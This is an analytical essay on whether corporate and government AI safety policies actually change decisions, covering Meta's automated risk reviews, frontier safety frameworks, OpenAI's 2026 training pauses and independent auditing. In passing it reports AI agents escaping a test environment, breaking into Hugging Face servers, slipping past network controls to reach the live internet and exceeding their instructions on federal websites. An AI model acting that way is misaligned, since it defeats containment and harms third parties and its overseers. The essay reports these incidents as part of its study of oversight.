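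The interview studies suggest that a policy may go unused because staff lack time, money or authority, because a launch deadline takes precedence, or because the policy is too vague to apply. More than 100 of the studies in the 2026 review describe policies, guidelines and tools as too abstract for real development work. Senior managers could fix much of this by providing staff, writing more specific rules and giving someone the power to delay a launch.

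Policies that staff do carry out tend to fail because nobody knows how to measure success, or because people use the wrong method. When ethics workers recommended fairness tools, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer. Deng and colleagues describe developers who tried to make a model fair by removing people's sex from the data, and others who ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what they meant.

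A lender might remove sex from its data but keep records of career breaks, which are more common among women. Its model can still put women at a disadvantage, even though the developers have completed the step on their checklist. Giving the ethics team more authority would not help here, because it would only make an ineffective step compulsory.

Outside pressure can also work against careful practice. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 people at 20 young AI companies. Many considered "AI" a vague marketing term but used it anyway to impress investors and clients. They often valued scientific rigor, but the people whose money they needed could not always recognize it or cared more about the business, so their public claims were less careful than they wanted their technical work to be. Investors who can't tell whether a company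 is rigorous give it little reason to spend money on testing.

### What the interviews leave out

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Some of those who declined cited nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with grievances may be more willing to talk, which would make companies look worse than they are. But people who know about the most serious cases may be the least free to talk, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

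Ahlawat and colleagues left out legal and policy teams because they wanted to study the people closest to the products. Yet their interviewees identified lawyers as the people who could overrule an executive. The employees who can stop a launch may often be people the researchers didn't interview. Many interviewees also admitted they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions.

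Launches that never happened are especially hard to study, so the studies probably miss some successes. A company has little reason to announce that it abandoned a harmful product, and an ethics worker who talks a team out of an idea in its first week may never learn how it would have turned out.

Surveys can also mislead. Ali and colleagues cite one in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that clients did not carry out. That group would include an auditor whose clients adopted 19 of 20 recommendations, so the figure does not show how often clients follow auditors' recommendations.

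Internal release records would be much better evidence because they could show what reviewers asked for, what the product team changed, which launches were delayed as a result and who overruled whom. Researchers rarely get that kind of access. In the 2026 review, 106 studies used interviews, but only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work. Deng and colleagues call for longer fieldwork, particularly at frontier developers, which are little studied even though several safety researchers there have publicly resigned or lost their jobs.

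### Meta's automated risk reviews

Product teams at Meta could not release a new feature to billions of users until risk assessors approved it. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments.

Under Meta's new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an AI-generated "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself then verifies that it has met the requirements before launch. People still review some projects, for example if the risks are new or the team wants more advice, but human review is no longer the default. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* also cites an earlier report by the technology news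 site The Information that privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches.

Meta told Fortune (2025) that it used technology for "low-risk decisions" and relied on human experts for new or complex issues. It neither confirmed nor denied the report's details. The internal documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. These areas don't sound low-risk, although many individual changes within them may be trivial.

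There is a reasonable case for automation. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, said a company that wants speed and quality will need more AI because people can only do so much. If software handles routine cases, experts have more time for difficult ones. An automated requirement that nobody can waive might also constrain a product team more than a human reviewer whom executives can overrule.

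However, Meta's system depends heavily on the product teams, which answer the questions and check their own compliance. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, noted that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. Allyn and Bond report that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

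Meta replied that it audits the automated decisions. How much protection that provides depends on how many decisions it audits and how it chooses them. Suppose, hypothetically, that the system approves 900 projects a year and misses a serious problem in nine of them. If auditors check a random 5 percent of projects, there is about a 63 percent chance (0.95⁹) that they select none of the nine. In most years, the audit would find no serious problem even if the auditors made no mistakes. Checking more projects that involve children or sensitive data would improve the odds, if teams described their projects accurately.

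The law seems to have influenced where Meta applied the change. An internal announcement said that decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with the company's Irish headquarters. Features are not obviously more dangerous in Europe than in the United States, so the exception probably reflects Europe's stricter regulation rather than evidence about risk. In the United States, current and former employees said that Meta's 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required privacy reviews. Automating these reviews could satisfy the requirement while making them less thorough.

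In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organization. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for product, explained the cuts by saying that technology could now handle routine work. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the reported number of cuts at more than 100. According to Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, the company still had more than 3,000 people working mainly on privacy and had invested over $8 billion in it since 2019. Those figures don't show whether any of these people can delay a launch.

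By March 2026, AI was a core part of the review program. Protti (2026) wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the AI identified legal requirements, filled in documents and caught possible problems before launch, making reviews faster and more accurate. According to Digital Watch's *New AI system improves product safety checks at Meta*, human experts remained central and the AI supported their judgment. This sounds more cautious than the 2025 plan, but experts could be central to the program without seeing most projects.

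Meta could test the claim of greater accuracy by asking experienced reviewers to assess a random sample of projects without seeing the AI's decisions, then comparing both sets of results with the problems that emerged after launch. It has offered some figures of this kind for content moderation, a separate program that decides which posts to remove. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's claim that its newer AI systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people when enforcing the rules and find 10 percent more violations. Employees said that the systems often misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Both accounts could be true, because average accuracy can improve while results get worse for some languages.

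## Frontier AI developers and their own safety frameworks

Responsible AI teams often have to rely on persuasion because no company rule specifies what must follow from a bad test result. The developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have published such rules. Their frontier safety frameworks set out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. A developer that follows these rules passes the counterfactual test, because a bad enough result leads to stronger safeguards or a delay. But the same company writes the rules and can change them, runs the tests, interprets the results, and decides whether to release the model.

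### Thresholds, safeguards and decision-makers

A safety framework links capability thresholds to safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model in cybersecurity as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

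At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. All three groups are part of the company. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that developers don't have to justify their safety decisions in any forum, but also that several have delayed or restricted deployments because of their own tests.

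Twelve developers published frameworks after a government summit on AI in Seoul in 2024, and the frameworks have since gained some legal force. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI imposes similar duties on companies that sign it. SB 53 makes the developer's own document the legal standard from the start, whereas employers in Edelman's history had to wait for judges to accept their procedures as a standard.

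### Three attempts to score the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the text of the twelve frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on their safety practices more broadly.

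| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Companies' own publications to the end of 2024 | Text of the frameworks | Public material to June 2026 and a survey |
| Criteria | 30 | 65 | 37 |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Middle | 53% (mean) | 18% (median) | D− (median) |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

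Wang and colleagues gave a company one point for each indicator if its own publications contained enough evidence that it had kept that part of its promise, and zero otherwise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a zero may mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept it without publishing the evidence. The ambiguity is greatest for the security of model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Companies averaged 17 percent on weight security, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, but a company has good reasons not to describe its defenses against theft. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the commitments changed what a company did, because it may have done the same things before it made them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they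 changed because of a commitment, which would help show whether the commitments had an effect.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the framework scores cover only what companies have written down. A company could test its models carefully without documenting much, or write an excellent policy and ignore it. But the wording affects whether anyone can catch a breach. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to show that they broke a commitment. It is often unclear who has a veto, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

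The totals are low partly because the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues adapted it from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. They also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. So nearly half of the typical company's shortfall comes from omitting commitments that a competitor has already made.

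The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to measuring conduct. It covers companies' policies as well as test results, outside testing and responses to incidents. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral, which came last and did not answer the survey, objected that the method penalizes companies whose customers can modify the models and add their own safeguards.

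None of the three projects observed a company deciding whether to release a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks are still limited, partly because there is little public information and no standard external audit.

### How the frameworks change

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions of the frameworks. Of the changes traced, 75 percent weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu then checked whether readers could learn what had changed from the company's own description of a revision. In the eight revisions that came with a written description but no marked-up text, the description failed to make 64 percent of the material changes clear. It omitted 30 percent and mentioned the other unclear changes without explaining what had changed or in which direction.

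The study also tests two explanations for the omissions. If the people who write change logs don't know about every edit, they should miss strengthenings as often as weakenings. If the cause is decoupling, companies should be more likely to leave out weakenings. Descriptions failed to make clear 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings, and the rate was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. This supports the decoupling explanation, although ordinary public relations would produce the same pattern.

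The coding is a weakness of the study. A language model from Anthropic's Claude family made the first pass, and Zhu, who had designed the coding rules, individually reviewed about a third of the results. No second person coded the documents independently. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another, which raises the 75 percent figure somewhat.

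### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if a model crossed a danger threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic has published marked-up text for every revision of the policy since version 2.2, so the change was not silent in Zhu's sense.

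Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes the reasons two people at Anthropic gave. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Finding a dangerous capability could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its rivals kept building. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead."

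Karnofsky argues that a strict rule can distort the evidence it depends on. If a test result would stop a company's most valuable project, the staff who interpret borderline results have a reason to be lenient. Removing the rule should make them more candid, but their findings may then change nothing. Anthropic could instead have kept the rule and let outsiders judge the tests, although that would not have answered Kaplan's objection about competitors.

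Whether a pause by one company reduces the total risk depends on what the others do. Suppose four developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 percent. If one developer pauses and the others change nothing, that chance falls to 3.0 percent. But if the other three rush to win its customers and their individual risks rise by a third, it returns to 3.9 percent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues more generally that one company's precautions are less effective if others don't adopt comparable ones. Kaplan's argument is reasonable if rivals would behave like this, but nobody has shown that they would.

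Other companies have made similar allowances for competition. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had added a clause letting it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors' models already make possible, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. The least careful developer could then lower the standard for everyone else. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally.

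Some critics had expected this. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in 2024 that companies would drop these policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate a long delay. The institute's graders want Anthropic to restore the commitment. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic says that it is still committed to safe scaling and that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause.

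SB 53 offers little protection against such a change. It penalizes developers for breaking their frameworks, but not for weakening them openly and explaining why. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the result as a detailed policy with no legal force alongside a vague one that the law can enforce. OpenAI published its own Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, explaining that the *Preparedness Framework* would remain the basis of its approach and would include practices that go beyond legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Companies may have an innocent reason for keeping two documents, since a company that risks a fine for every broken promise might otherwise delete its more ambitious ones. But this may also let it break the promises that matter most for safety without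 penalty.

Anthropic's staff explained the change by citing incentives and rivals, not new evidence that its models were safer than it had feared, so competition explains the change better than safety evidence does. This doesn't mean the old commitment was insincere. If Anthropic had come to doubt that it would pause alone, deleting the promise was more honest than keeping it for show. Meyer and Rowan thought that such an admission would destroy an organization's legitimacy, but Anthropic still came first in the institute's ranking five months later, perhaps because its main competitors had weakened their promises too.

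### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in the same month that Anthropic changed its policy. It was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies and published Gallagher's essay, alleges that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning behavior the developer did not intend. SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, so violating the framework would also violate the law.

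OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards." On page 29, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. In response to criticism, the company said the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had intended the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model was also capable of long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a task for a long time without supervision. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

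OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. Its interpretation of the framework therefore requires the safeguards only after a finding that its tests can't reliably produce. The company could still apply them as a precaution, but no realistic test result would oblige it to. Even if OpenAI is right about what the framework meant, this part of the framework does poorly on the counterfactual test.

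Some facts favor OpenAI. It gave the model the High rating itself, although a lower rating would have avoided the dispute, and it pointed out the possible discrepancy in its own report. People often discover that a rule is unclear only when they first apply it. But OpenAI found the problem before the release and could have corrected the wording first or applied the stricter safeguards in the meantime. Instead, it settled the question in its own favor and released the model.

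No outside body could resolve the disagreement before the release, although developers have since agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors. Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what would count as a violation of a developer's own framework. The $1 million fine would also be tiny for a company that Gallagher values at $730 billion, equivalent to 14 cents for someone with $100,000. A public finding that OpenAI had broken the law would probably hurt it more than the fine.

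Precise thresholds can lead to disputes as well. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent and argued that the rule did not cover models designed for coding. A later model scored 49 percent, just under the limit. On a test with 1,000 questions, sampling error alone is about three percentage points, so a score of 49 percent would not show that the model's true rate was below the limit. Outsiders could at least see that a model had exceeded the threshold, which is difficult under the vaguer frameworks.

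### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

OpenAI's conduct later in 2026 is the best evidence that test results and incidents can change a frontier developer's plans. In July a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted the work in stages.

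OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behavior, for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI said it paused mainly because of the break-in and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company described "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work. Fortune (2026) reported that, under the new procedures, staff must stop a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

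In a new failure on September 20, an agent that was supposed to use an offline copy of the web found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had assumed in its safety case, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable, that the model could not access the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then began a wider pause of all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

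On September 28, during this pause, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorized behavior.

Outside pressure could explain much of this. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the September pause hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. Lawmakers and technical experts were pressing developers to slow down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes resignations, widely shared warnings by former researchers,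 and an internal meeting at which chief executive Sam Altman discussed pausing jointly with rivals. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A training pause costs a company less if it can use the same chips to serve customers. News of the GPT-6.1 decision came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

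The president had just told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes," so OpenAI was not trying to forestall an imminent federal order. OpenAI also held its annual conference for software developers on the day of the White House meeting. A company that cared mainly about appearances would have had a strong reason to present a new model there.

A public accident creates both safety evidence and outside pressure, so it is hard to tell which one led to a company's response. Decisions based on evidence that only the company has are more informative. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused access to a model built for long tasks after it failed, during limited use by staff, in ways the company's tests had missed. The evidence of problems with GPT-6.1 also appears to have come from inside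 the company. OpenAI could have kept quiet about both sets of problems and released the models.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1 and launched it with stronger safeguards by September 11, then held back its successor later that month. OpenAI faced the same competitors both times, but the successor had fallen short on unauthorized behavior. The comparison is imperfect because public pressure grew between the two decisions. Safety evidence probably changed OpenAI's decisions, while outside pressure made the company willing to act on less evidence.

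It is less clear that the framework changed them. The possible Critical rating contributed to the August pause, which is how the *Preparedness Framework* is meant to work. But OpenAI has not published the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet, so outsiders can't check whether the next model meets it. The company wrote in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, and Axios reported that it was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but called full safety cases an aspiration. OpenAI has since introduced reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

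In this case, OpenAI was more cautious than its policy required, which is unusual. It paused alone even though it had weakened its written promises to do so. That is better than the reverse, but without a published rule, whether the company pauses depends on who is in charge and how much a delay would hurt the company at the time.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, within weeks of holding back GPT-6.1. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but gave few details.

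Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

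Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule to inform an outside evaluator, and a company can enforce that rule sincerely while also being glad to see a critic leave. The messages would help settle the matter, as would OpenAI's treatment of employees who shared equally sensitive information for commercial reasons. METR had already published a detailed report on the break-in in late August, so the dismissals did not suppress that investigation. They could still affect the next one, because outside evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, and employees who are unsure what they may disclose will probably disclose less.

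## Oversight that detects or changes such decisions

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but could have chosen not to invite anyone. In several of the earlier cases too, the organization under scrutiny chose its examiner, supplied the evidence or decided what would follow from a bad result. Outside oversight is meant to take some of those choices away from the organization. The best evidence that this can work comes from pollution control, where a second person can repeat a measurement at the same chimney.

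### Auditors whom the client cannot choose

An auditor can reveal that an organization's safety evidence is false or missing, but one who depends on that organization for future contracts has a reason to keep quiet.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The system had formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory would cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The state regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them only as a formality.

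Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 of these plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of these auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

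Under the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants they had not chosen, so the improvement came from the arrangement rather than from recruiting more honest people.

Pollution also fell at the plants under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had improved the most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest report put those plants at the greatest risk. The regulator was also willing to act; in its files on the plants from 2008 to 2011, Duflo and colleagues found 4,269 penalties and other measures, from warning letters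 to orders to cut off the electricity.

The researchers introduced their changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. If a second team repeats even a fifth of the readings, an auditor who falsifies five has about a two in three chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one of them checked.

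AI auditing today looks more like the old system in Gujarat. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) observe that most AI auditors publish neither their results nor their methods, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients, and that no standard procedure exists. They want public criteria, accredited auditors and at least partial disclosure of results. They all work at BABL AI, a firm that has carried out bias audits under New York's hiring law.

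Their proposal differs from the Gujarat experiment in two ways. They would let the client pay the auditor, provided there were rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. They also prefer audits in which the company tests its own system and the auditor checks the documentation, because auditors who run the tests themselves may be poor judges of their own work. The Gujarat results count against both choices. Safeguards on paper had not kept client-paid auditors honest, and only a second physical measurement exposed them. An auditor who read only the plants' paperwork would have had no independent measurements to check it against.

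Lam and colleagues also raise what the accounting scholar Michael Power calls the "regress of mistrust": if people stop trusting the company and trust its auditor instead, someone then has to audit the auditor. The regress need not go on forever. The colleges in Gujarat had no clients among the plants and had to repeat only a fraction of the auditors' work.

### What may not carry over from pollution to AI

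Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries, and there are at least three reasons to take this caution seriously for AI.

One difference is that pollutants have legal limits, whereas New York's hiring law sets no limit, so even an honest audit need not change anything. The experiment improved the evidence, but emissions fell because the evidence already had consequences.

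Repeating the measurement is also harder. Half of the repeat visits in Gujarat took place within ten days of the audit, using the same methods at the same outlet. Two competent teams testing a chatbot might choose different questions and find very different failure rates, which wouldn't show that either had lied. The company could also give auditors a more heavily filtered version than the one it sells. (Plants had a similar opportunity, since they knew the audit dates and could run their pollution controls on the day.)

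Gujarat had 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants for them to audit in the experiment's first year, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and few outside groups can test them. Random assignment would therefore keep sending the same few evaluators to the same few companies, and some of those evaluators may hope to work at those companies.

The design should transfer best to systems whose failures someone can count from records. A second team could recalculate a fifth of New York's bias audits from the employers' data, and would probably soon notice an audit that had used random scores. It could also recalculate the share of sepsis cases a hospital's model missed, or review a sample of an insurer's denials.

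### When inspectors make promises stick

An auditor usually examines what an organization hands over. An inspector can also check whether staff follow the policy, for example by asking to see the alerts they were supposed to review last Tuesday. Inspection is the most direct way to catch policy-practice decoupling.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when a promise of self-regulation leads to better behavior, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

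The first two findings can both hold because they concern different moments. A manager who promises to find and fix violations because a prosecutor is threatening the company may only want to end the threat, while one who volunteers has their own reason to do the work. Regular inspections then make it harder to neglect that work later. Watching competitors may also help, because a company that spends money on compliance doesn't then lose business to one that cheats. This is relevant to Anthropic, which dropped its commitment to pause because rivals would not stop too.

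An earlier paper by the same researchers studied an Environmental Protection Agency self-policing program. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) quotes its conclusions. On average, facilities that joined had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators then inspected them less. The researchers found strong evidence of both effects among facilities with clean records, and no evidence of either among facilities with worse ones. So the regulators seem to have reduced inspections at roughly the right facilities. But the same practice could make inspection ceremonial if an agency started to treat a facility's promise to police itself as a reason not to inspect it.

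Neither study was a randomized experiment, and facilities that volunteer may differ from the rest in ways the data don't capture. The result about poor compliers is still a warning for AI policy, because self-regulation did least for the facilities that most needed to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that it cannot replace traditional enforcement. An AI regulator would also have trouble telling good organizations from bad ones, because most have used these systems for too short a time to have much of a record.

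Inspectors also need access to records. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The review examined how DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, accessed data at six agencies, and was not specifically about AI. The GAO could not establish how much access DOGE had or whether it had followed security rules, because agencies withheld records. Two of them also disputed the GAO's authority to investigate. Australia's Ombudsman, by contrast, had the power to compel documents during Robodebt but did not use it.

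### The American rule: no evidence, no deployment

Audits and inspections often come after an organization has committed to a system. A rule requiring safety evidence before use could catch the problem earlier, while it is still easy to stop.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set such a rule for federal agencies on April 3, 2025, in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum applies its strictest requirements to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. It must also monitor the system afterward, train its operators, and, when appropriate, give the people affected access to human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had 365 days to document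 these steps for their high-impact systems and had to stop using any that did not comply.

The impact assessment would help anyone applying the counterfactual test, because the agency has to record the expected benefits, direct costs and any expected savings along with the risks. A reviewer within the agency who did not help develop the system must identify concerns, and the agency must pass any comments to the official who accepts the risk before that official signs. An official who signs under the American rule would find it harder to claim ignorance than Robodebt's ministers, who could plausibly say that nobody had told them about averaging.

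The rule has weak points, too. The reviewer works for the agency that wants the system. OMB encourages agencies to have officials who are accountable for the program's results accept the risk. That accountability gives the officials a stake in the outcome but also a reason to approve the system. Agencies set their own standards for adequate performance. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The same officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Waivers need a written justification, a report to OMB within 30 days, renewed certification each year and, where the law permits, a public summary. However, OMB also expects the chief AI officers who grant these waivers to promote their agencies' use of AI.

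FedScoop contacted 28 agencies in April 2026 for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for 90 high-impact systems in use, and had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, although its own inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update and did not respond.

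Of the cases here, the four systems that Veterans Affairs withdrew come closest to showing that the rule changes decisions. It isn't clear whether the department withdrew them because any had failed a test or because that was easier than doing the paperwork. Agencies filled in the fields themselves, and nobody has published a comparison of what they wrote with what they did.

### How agencies step around the category

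An agency can also avoid the requirements by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft office assistants at one of its laboratories, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes may well have been correct, since a program that drafts emails rarely affects anyone's rights. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses in April. By September its inspector general was telling it to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

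Outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, which was also the difficulty in New York. In August, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for federal agencies, advised that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

Froude (2026) argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) avoids the "high-impact" label by pointing out that a person reviews the software's output. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a group that has used public records requests to obtain documents about the department's surveillance. Under M-25-21, a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, which supports Froude's criticism. The department's position would be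 sound only if its officers reached their decisions mainly on grounds other than the software's output.

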